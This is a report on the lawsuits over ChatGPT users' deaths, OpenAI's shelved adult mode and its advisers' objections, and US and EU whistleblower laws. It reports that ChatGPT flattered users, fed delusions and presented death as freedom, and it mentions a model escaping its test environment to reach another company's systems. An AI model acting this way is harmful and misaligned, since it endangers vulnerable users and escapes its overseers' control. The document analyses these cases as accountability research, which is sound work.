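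| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself | 1 | Federal court | A judge allowed it to continue in April 2026 |

The figure of 33 comes from *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a local news report published by The San Francisco Focal on 1 December. One of the newest cases is that of Mathias Habib, who died at 15 in April 2026, long after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model and published its estimates. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and presented death as freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental illness.

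In the Soelberg case, the family says ChatGPT fed his delusions in the weeks before the murder-suicide. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because the family had also sued in state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling was procedural and did not address what OpenAI knew.

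San Francisco Superior Court began combining the California state cases in February 2026, when its *Order Re* (2026) joined 12 of them. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed it. The order paused every case and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over, which delayed any disputes over internal documents. Coordination may help the plaintiffs obtain those documents later. Their lawyers expect to request terabytes of data, and a single judge can order OpenAI to produce its GPT-4o files once for all the cases.

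Whether strict product liability applies depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would leave the families to prove negligence. The families argue that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product design defects.

The families also have yet to produce an internal warning about sycophancy from before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, though one may exist in OpenAI's files. Seven of the suits claim that the company released the model "despite internal warnings that the product was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", in the words of a press release quoted by MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The public evidence from that time is about rushed tests for catastrophic risks. The known complaints about sycophancy came almost a year later, from staff who tried out the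 April 2025 update.

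## October 2025 to 2026: Clinical advisers and ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The warnings about it are better documented than those about GPT-4o because newspapers described them before any launch. The bluntest came in January 2026 from a council of eight experts OpenAI had appointed three months earlier to advise it on users' well-being.

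### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025, seven weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. Several members specialise in children. David Bickham, of Boston Children's Hospital, researches young people's use of social media, and Mathilde Cerioli works for a nonprofit concerned with AI and children. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, used to run the California Endowment, a health foundation. Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr are professors who study or build technology for mental health. The other two came from Stanford and Oxford, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*.

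None of the council's eight members was a specialist in suicide prevention, a gap that Ars Technica found striking, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI also has a separate network of doctors, including psychiatrists, that helps shape and test ChatGPT's replies.

The council's role is to advise OpenAI, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI, through regular check-ins and recurring meetings. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". This division of labour is reasonable because it stops a company from blaming its advisers for a bad launch. But OpenAI did not promise to publish the council's advice or to explain why it rejected any of it.

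The advisers have had some influence over features that OpenAI had already decided to build. Before the council formally existed, individual members helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first and how to word its messages to parents whose teenager seemed to be in distress. The council also contributed to Trusted Contact, a later feature that can alert someone close to a user in a serious safety situation. A trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour. This is a change from August 2025, when the company described human review only for threats to other people.

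### Altman's case for adult mode

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He had not told employees beforehand, and the post frustrated some of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

In the post, which Dataconomy (2025) reproduced in part, Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company had now mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax most of the restrictions.

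When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT would still refuse content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently. OpenAI had said in a May 2024 document that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said the company wanted people to have as much control as the law and other people's rights allowed, but would never permit deepfakes, according to Michigan Public (2024).

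The argument that adults should be free to use adult mode is serious. They can legally buy erotic novels, and most who would use the feature are probably in no danger from it. OpenAI estimated that only about 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. But that estimate was for a chatbot that refused to write erotica, and the feature might raise the figure. Altman also had a commercial motive. He had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal.

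His post gave no figures to support his claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problems. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published improved test results from its work with more than 170 mental health experts, but the chatbot it tested did not yet offer erotic conversation.

### Steven Adler's demand for proof

Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI when it banned erotic uses of its models in 2021. In a New York Times essay republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he wrote that his team had worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, rather than about erotica itself. The team also thought volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people who were already struggling. Adler wrote that OpenAI had lacked the tools to manage these risks in 2021, and argued that it should prove it had them now if it did.

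He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data. OpenAI's October estimates included no earlier figures for comparison, and he called them a small step.

Adler had recently studied the case of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. Brooks had written repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm he had suffered. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the trust and safety team. Adler told Nolan that the signal from OpenAI's detection software was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT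 and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to distress.

Adler had left OpenAI and had no access to its newer tests, so he could not show that the old risks remained. He argued that the company should have to produce the evidence. Altman wanted to lift a restriction on the grounds that something had changed, and only OpenAI had the data to show it.

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has since promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. That would be more than a year after Adler asked for quarterly reports.

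### The January 2026 meeting

In January OpenAI briefed the council on its progress with adult mode. All eight members objected, the Journal reported, though it is unclear whether they took a formal vote. They warned that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

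ChatGPT had no adult mode to study, so the advisers were making a prediction. They could point to cases such as Alex Taylor's. Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had murdered her. In April 2025 he told the chatbot that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. Nolan wrote that officers shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. His case did not involve erotica, and he was already seriously ill, but it shows how dangerous losing a chatbot can be for someone attached to it.

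It also weakens the argument for launching adult mode as an experiment. Unlike a break reminder, an erotic companion would be hard to withdraw, because losing it could hurt the people who had become most dependent on it.

OpenAI planned some safeguards for adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the feature would produce only text, with no erotic images, voice or video, and that a spokesperson called the result smut, not pornography. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reported that the company was also training its models to discourage exclusive attachment and encourage real-life relationships, and that it planned to study long-term effects. The text-only limit would prevent deepfakes but do little about dependence, because people can fall in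 love with a chatbot through text alone.

If OpenAI launched the feature and a user came to harm, the meeting would be important evidence in court. A plaintiff would not have to argue that the company should have known of the risk, because its own advisers had described it. Punitive damages would still depend on whether the warning reached senior management. Companies have an incentive not to consult experts, because doing so can leave evidence that they knew of a risk. The rule on constructive knowledge, which covers what a company should have known, only partly offsets this incentive.

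### What OpenAI's own staff had flagged

The Journal reported that employees had drawn up a similar list of risks. They feared that people would use adult mode compulsively, replace friends and romantic partners with it, and drift towards more extreme content.

OpenAI's engineers found it harder than expected to reliably undo the training that taught its models to avoid sexual content. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios involving bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. These details come from a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

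OpenAI had faced a similar problem in 2021, when, Adler recalled, a customer ran a text-based role-playing game on its technology. An analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI introduced the sexual content. Newer models are much easier to control, but the company still had good reason to expect problems when Altman set a launch date two months away.

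### How many minors would get through

To keep minors out, OpenAI relied on software that guesses a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. At one point it was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to the Journal. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so if the software checked each of them once and was equally accurate for all of them, the number it misread would be:

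0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

Many of the 12 million would never ask for erotica. The software probably also mistakes 17-year-olds for adults more often than it does 13-year-olds, which would make the average case less alarming. On the other hand, the 12% does not include teenagers who borrow a parent's account, and repeated checks could let more minors through. If the software made five independent guesses about a minor, the chance of at least one wrong "adult" result would be 1 − 0.88⁵, or about 47%. But a teenager who writes like an adult on Monday will probably do so on Friday, so the guesses would not really be independent and the true figure would be lower.

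OpenAI could reduce the 12% error rate by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors. Of the error rates in the table, only the 12% was reported, and the rest are invented. The table assumes 700 million adult users, based on the 800 million weekly users of October 2025 minus the minors.

| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
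|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12% (12 million) | 3% (21 million) |
| Stricter | 6% (6 million) | 8% (56 million) |
| Very strict | 2% (2 million) | 20% (140 million) |

At the very strict setting, 140 million adults would have to prove their age another way or accept a teenager's version of ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with treating adults like adults. The setting would still let 2 million minors through.

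OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but an error rate that is acceptable for turning on extra protections may be far too high for unlocking sexual content.

The same weakness affects ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. This version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings, and OpenAI enrols every user under 18 whom it can detect, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). A 14-year-old whom the software takes for an adult does not get these protections. Teenagers whom it identifies correctly are not fully protected either. In October, Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable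 risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed adult mode and had just been on a leave of absence. The company told her it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she had raised, TechSpot reported.

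Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company might use a complaint as a pretext to silence a critic, but a critic can also commit misconduct, and a colleague's complaint can be sincere but mistaken. The date of the complaint would be the most useful evidence. If the colleague complained before Beiermeister spoke against adult mode, retaliation is less likely, though managers could still have treated the complaint more harshly because of her views. It would also help to know who made the decision and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other executives. Even if her account is right, whistleblower statutes might not protect her, because they do not cover every safety objection.

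Whatever the motive, OpenAI lost a senior opponent of the feature in the same month that its advisers objected to it.

### From delay to indefinite hold

OpenAI missed Altman's December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed adult mode again and gave no new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as intelligence and personalisation, and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

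In late March the company put the project on hold indefinitely. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any decision. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported that the company also said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject. Five months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI could relax its restrictions safely. He may have meant only that ChatGPT had become better at handling distress, but the company now conceded that it lacked much of the evidence Adler had asked for.

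In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. Nobody had reported a launch by early December 2026.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The council's warning alone did not stop the project. OpenAI had already decided to proceed when it heard the warning in January, and in early March it was still telling the press that adult mode was coming.

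Technical failures better explain the early delays. OpenAI could not release a product that wrote illegal scenarios, and the filters could not have been fixed by December, however much the chief executive wanted the launch. Technical failures explain the indefinite hold less well, because engineering problems usually lead to a later date and OpenAI was defending its age checks as normal for the industry.

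Business priorities best explain the timing of the final decision. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video app, in the same week, and described both projects as "side quests" that distracted from tools such as coding assistants. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI had also discussed internally whether to scrap adult mode entirely.

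These explanations overlap, because the harm that the advisers feared also made the product a worse investment. That same week, OpenAI listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a document for investors, The Next Web reported. An investor who had read about a "sexy suicide coach" in the Journal ten days earlier could easily see the danger of another lawsuit. Staff objections may have added to the pressure. One senior employee left over the project and told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". The warnings probably contributed, mainly by making adult mode look expensive. There is no sign that they would have been enough if it had promised large profits.

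### Advice and the power to block a launch

Clinical experts can have much more power than OpenAI gave its council. In American hospitals, a research ethics board, known as an institutional review board, must approve most studies on people before they begin.

| | OpenAI's Expert Council | US research ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| When it gives its view | On adult mode, after the company had decided to proceed | Before the study begins |
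| What it can do | Advise and ask questions | Require changes or refuse approval |
| Who can overrule its objection | OpenAI | Nobody at the hospital |
| Records | OpenAI has promised none to the public | The board must keep minutes that include its votes |

These boards oversee research, not commercial chatbots, so OpenAI did not need their approval for adult mode. Giving the council a veto would also have drawbacks. Eight academics would decide what hundreds of millions of adults may read, and they might be too cautious, since the public would blame them for a death but not for blocking a harmless product. A weaker power could avoid some of these drawbacks. For example, a unanimous objection might delay a launch by 60 days and require the company to publish its reply.

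OpenAI sometimes stops a launch on safety grounds. In September 2026 it withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI could also have set a bar for adult mode before anyone knew the test results, such as a maximum share of minors whom the software may mistake for adults. With a limit of 1%, the 12% error rate would have blocked the launch even if every adviser had supported it.

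## 2025–2026: What whistleblower laws protect

The staff who had doubts about the April 2025 update and adult mode had no power to stop a launch. Whether an employer may punish such staff for speaking up depends on how the law classes their warning. Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, a limit the Right to Warn letter criticized in 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some warnings about AI catastrophes. New York protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and a bill in the US Congress would apply a similar standard to AI companies nationwide.

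### The five laws compared

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation | Government or law enforcement; a superior; a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | Damages, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
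| SB 53 (California Labor Code, section 1107.1) | Employees who handle the gravest risks at developers of the largest models | Danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk"; a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | California's attorney general; federal authorities; a superior; a colleague with the same kind of job who can act | Court orders, legal fees, and whatever other laws allow |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of the law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body, usually after trying the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
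| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and paid contractors, current or former | A breach of federal law involving AI; failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; weak security around advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress; a superior or a colleague able to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU law | The employer; public authorities; the public in some cases | Compensation and other remedies under national law |

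Under all five, workers who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable grounds for their belief. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin describes the federal bill as requiring only good faith. But the bill's text requires a reasonable belief, so a sincere but unfounded fear might not qualify.

None of the four American provisions protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. Yet that is how the public learned about the testers' doubts over the April update, the argument about the Tumbler Ridge account and the advisers' objections to adult mode. The EU directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities did not respond properly to an earlier report or when the public is in imminent danger.

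### Reports of illegal conduct

Most staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google seeking protection would start with section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, because the companies are headquartered in the state. The section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at the leading AI companies.

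Its weakness is that the employee must connect the concern to a law. A tester who disliked the April 2025 update might have argued that OpenAI was deceiving consumers by presenting it as an improvement. But few people who test a chatbot's tone would think of consumer law, and a court might not have accepted the argument.

The statute protects more disclosures as legislators pass more laws. SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, took effect in January 2026. An employee who reasonably believes that a company is ignoring its suicide-prevention procedure can now report this as a breach of the law. A year earlier, the employee could have reported it only as a danger.

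Federal law adds little protection. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies whose reports involve securities or shareholder fraud. Neither the Act nor the SEC's rule against impeding reports would do much for someone concerned about users' mental health.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a test of its hacking ability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Protection for an employee who warned about a chatbot's tone would be even more doubtful.

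### SB 53 and the 50-person threshold

SB 53 goes beyond illegality, but only for disasters on a very large scale. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, sets out a definition of catastrophic risk with two requirements. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

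- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft
- escaping the control of its developer or user

The harms in the lawsuits against OpenAI do not fit this definition. Each user's crisis arose in separate conversations, so even 5,000 such crises might not count as a single incident. A lawyer could argue that releasing one faulty update to everybody is a single incident. Even if that argument succeeded, flattering a user or encouraging a delusion is not on the definition's list of conduct.

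A second part of SB 53 is more useful to staff because it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids materially false statements about those risks. An employee who learns that the company has skipped a test it promised in its framework can report that without showing that 50 lives are in danger. If the law had existed in May 2024, staff who thought OpenAI was breaking its own published procedures in the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o could have used it. Staff worried about emotional dependence could have used it only if the company had included that risk in its framework, and perhaps not even then, because the law defines a framework as covering catastrophic risks.

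The protection is strong for employees who qualify. An employee who sues has to show only that, on the balance of probabilities, the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the punishment would deter colleagues from speaking up, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing.

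Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, which an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use. Anyone who reports a concern through it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any in which they are accused. If a similar rule had covered concerns about users' mental health in 2025, establishing what OpenAI's directors knew before the April update would have been much easier.

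The public would still learn little about employees' reports to the state, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports, so readers may learn how many the office reviewed but not which companies they concerned.

### How SB 53 became narrower

SB 53 protects only an "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include a catastrophe that has happened, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A researcher who tests whether a model can help build a weapon qualifies, but a model designer who judges ChatGPT's tone or an engineer who comes across evidence of danger while working on something else probably does not.

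SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 was substantially amended on 5 September 2025, 24 days before it became law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

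The bill created "enhanced whistleblower protections", according to the legislature's analysis. An earlier California Assembly analysis listed Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project among its sponsors, and Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups among its supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups would oppose it unless legislators amended it. The Assembly's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to recent changes to the bill.

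Calling SB 53's protection an "illusion" is too harsh for employees who work on weapons or loss of control, but fair for those who assume the new law covers warnings about suicidal users. SB 53 also leaves section 1102.5 intact and confirms that employees outside the narrow group can use that older law to report breaches of SB 53. The late narrowing therefore weakened protection for warnings about danger much more than for reports that a company had broken its own framework.

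SB 53 applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A firm that builds companion chatbots on smaller models, or on a model it rents from another company, has no obligations to its staff under the law, even if its users are vulnerable.

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

New York's section 740 used to protect disclosures only if they involved both a breach of the law and a danger to the public. Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, either has been enough. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of illegality.

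Workers must normally try in good faith to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip that step if, for example, they reasonably believe the danger is imminent and serious, or that reporting internally would endanger a child's welfare. The second exception could matter if a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. But OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and a New York statute may not help employees who work in California.

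Federal law has long protected government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger," and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a police chief had told a newspaper that understaffing was making parks and a busy road less safe. The federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It said the law does not protect warnings about harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions.

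Those factors would distinguish between two testers' reports of the same worry. One tester might write that a new model "feels off", while the other writes that the model told simulated users to stop taking psychiatric medication in 40 of 200 test conversations, and that the launch is on Thursday. Only the second report gives a measure of likelihood, a date and a grave consequence, although both testers may have noticed the same fault. New York courts need not follow a federal ruling about a different statute, but they would probably want similar details.

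The law protects vague warnings less well than specific ones, which gives companies an incentive not to measure risks. When a company does not measure a risk, its staff's warnings about it are vaguer. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no finished test for sycophancy, so its testers had little more than their own judgement to report.

### The federal bill

Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators from both parties. The bill uses the danger standard and would cover public safety, public health and national security. Coons argued that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators, researchers or the public do (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, argued that insiders may be the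 first to recognise that something has gone wrong.

Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US Secretary of Labor. If the secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Someone on $300,000 a year who won after two years without work would get double back pay, or $1.2 million, plus interest, compensation and legal fees. Daniel Kokotajlo had more than that at stake when he left OpenAI, with about $1.7 million of equity. The bill does not mention lost equity, but a judge could probably restore it, because the bill covers threats against former employees and lets a court order "any other appropriate remedy".

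Under the bill, no contract could take these rights away or force the worker into private arbitration. OpenAI could not have used its old exit agreements to stop a former employee from writing to Congress, but it could still have used them against someone who criticised the company on television, because the bill does not protect public statements.

Supporters of the bill have found several gaps in it. The most important for chatbots is that the bill protects a report of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, but not a report of the danger alone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people who report concerns about AI, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment want Congress to delete the quoted phrase. Their *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) calls the requirement undefined.

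A tester might find a dangerous fault on Monday and tell a manager that afternoon. If the manager removes the tester from the project on Tuesday, the company could argue that the bill does not protect Monday's report, because the company had not yet had time to respond and therefore had not failed to act. A court might reject that reading, but employees should not have to rely on that when deciding whether to report a danger.

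AIWI also points out that the bill covers only current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill defines an employer as somebody who pays the worker, which leaves out an unpaid adviser. It also excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", with word processors and map software as examples. Meta might argue that this describes a chatbot inside Instagram, though an employee could reply that another part of the definition covers machine learning in general. The bill borrows the Labor Department procedure for airline whistleblowers, which normally gives a worker only 90 days to complain, although it allows up to six years for a lawsuit.

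### Europe's directive and the AI Office

The EU directive covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects self-employed consultants, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, and colleagues who help someone report. It also reverses the burden of proof, so an employer that punishes someone after they report has to show that it had other grounds.

The directive protects a narrower range of reports, those about breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act, Europe's main law on artificial intelligence, brings breaches of that Act within the directive from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. For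 about the first eight months, people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act alone had confidentiality but not the directive's protection against retaliation.

Two parts of the Act could apply to chatbots that harm users. The Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include serious effects on public health. It is not settled how far either rule covers sycophancy.

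In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until no later than December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The proposal would not change Article 87, so the same people would be protected, but they would have fewer breaches to report until the postponed rules applied. The delay would make little difference to staff who work on ChatGPT, because the rules most relevant to a general chatbot are the bans and the duties on general-purpose models.

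National laws can protect more disclosures than the EU directive does. Since 2014, Ireland, where OpenAI, Meta and Google have European offices, has protected workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if it involves no breach of EU law. A tester in Dublin may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

### How four people would fare

The table applies each law to someone in a position like those described in earlier sections. It assumes the person tells a manager first and works where the law applies. No court has decided any of these questions for an AI company, so "likely" and "unlikely" are predictions.

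| Person | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | New York | Federal bill, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who finds an update sycophantic | Unlikely | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Investigator who wants the police told about a user | Uncertain | No | Uncertain | Likely | Unlikely |
| Outside clinical adviser who warns of dependence | Unlikely | No | Uncertain, and only if a contractor | Uncertain, and only if paid | Uncertain |
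| Executive who opposes a feature | Uncertain | Unlikely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The tester's chances of protection depend mostly on what the tester reports. "Sycophantic" only describes a fault, so the tester would have to explain how it could injure somebody. Under the federal bill, the tester would also have to believe that the company was failing to deal with it, which is easier to show once managers have heard the warning and launched anyway.

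An investigator like those who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account has the best claim under the federal bill. The managers had seen a possible danger to public safety and decided not to tell the police, which the investigator could reasonably call a failure to respond. Phoning the police without permission would be riskier, because the bill protects only "lawful" acts and handing over a user's private messages might break privacy law.

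Section 1102.5 could protect the investigator even if the employer committed no offence. In 2015 a California appeals court applied it to a dental worker who had told the police that she suspected a colleague of stealing her ring. But describing gun violence to a chatbot may not be an offence, and it is unclear whether a report to Canadian police about a Canadian user would count. SB 53 would not protect the investigator, because the number of casualties was well below its threshold and a human being carried out the shooting.

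Clinical advisers have the least protection in the United States. California's two laws cover only employees, and the members of OpenAI's council are outside advisers. New York's law and the federal bill could cover an adviser hired as a contractor, but an unpaid adviser would have no claim under the federal bill and a doubtful one in New York. In Europe, outside advisers could qualify for protection, but a warning that erotic conversations could make people dependent would still have to point to a breach of EU law. Advisers have less to lose than employees, usually a seat on a panel and perhaps a fee, but those bound by a confidentiality agreement could still face a lawsuit for repeating the warning outside the company.

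Whether section 1102.5 could protect an executive such as Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI fired after she had opposed adult mode, depends on what she told her colleagues. It could protect a warning that the age checks would let in millions of minors and that this would break a particular law, but not a strategic opinion that the feature was unwise. A danger standard would help an executive who could describe the harm but not name the law.

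She would still have to rebut OpenAI's stated reason for firing her, that she discriminated against a colleague. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one could prove her dismissal was retaliation. That is true of outsiders, but the stronger laws have a burden of proof designed for such disputes. If a protected report had contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove clearly that it would have fired her anyway. A well-documented complaint from the colleague could meet that burden.

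### Trade secrets, leaks and weak reports

The main argument for a broader standard is that employees may see a harm before it becomes obvious, while legislators write laws afterward. Opponents worry about what would happen if companies could no longer discipline people who pass on information about lawful products.

A useful warning may include trade secrets, such as unpublished test results or details of how the company trained the model. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have that immunity. Because the federal bill protects only lawful acts, the company could then argue that disclosing the secret was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect the employee either. Congress could avoid this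 by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

The risk of security leaks is a stronger objection. A report that explains how someone could steal a model would help a thief. The federal bill would let staff send such a report to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices vary in their experience of handling secrets. SB 53 is stricter. It limits outside reports to the state attorney general and federal authorities, and state officials must weigh security and trade secrets before they pass a report on. The objection is much weaker for a warning about flattery or dependence, which would embarrass a company without helping anyone attack it.

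Regulators might also receive many weak reports. If all the testers at the hypothetical company in the first section wrote to a regulator, about five in six reports would be false alarms. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a report to protect their job, because the burden of proof would then shift towards the employer.

A false alarm does little harm when it goes to a manager, and companies pay testers to raise alarms. New York's rule that workers should normally try the employer first keeps many reports from reaching regulators. The requirement that a danger be specific filters out others, including some from good testers who cannot yet explain what is wrong.

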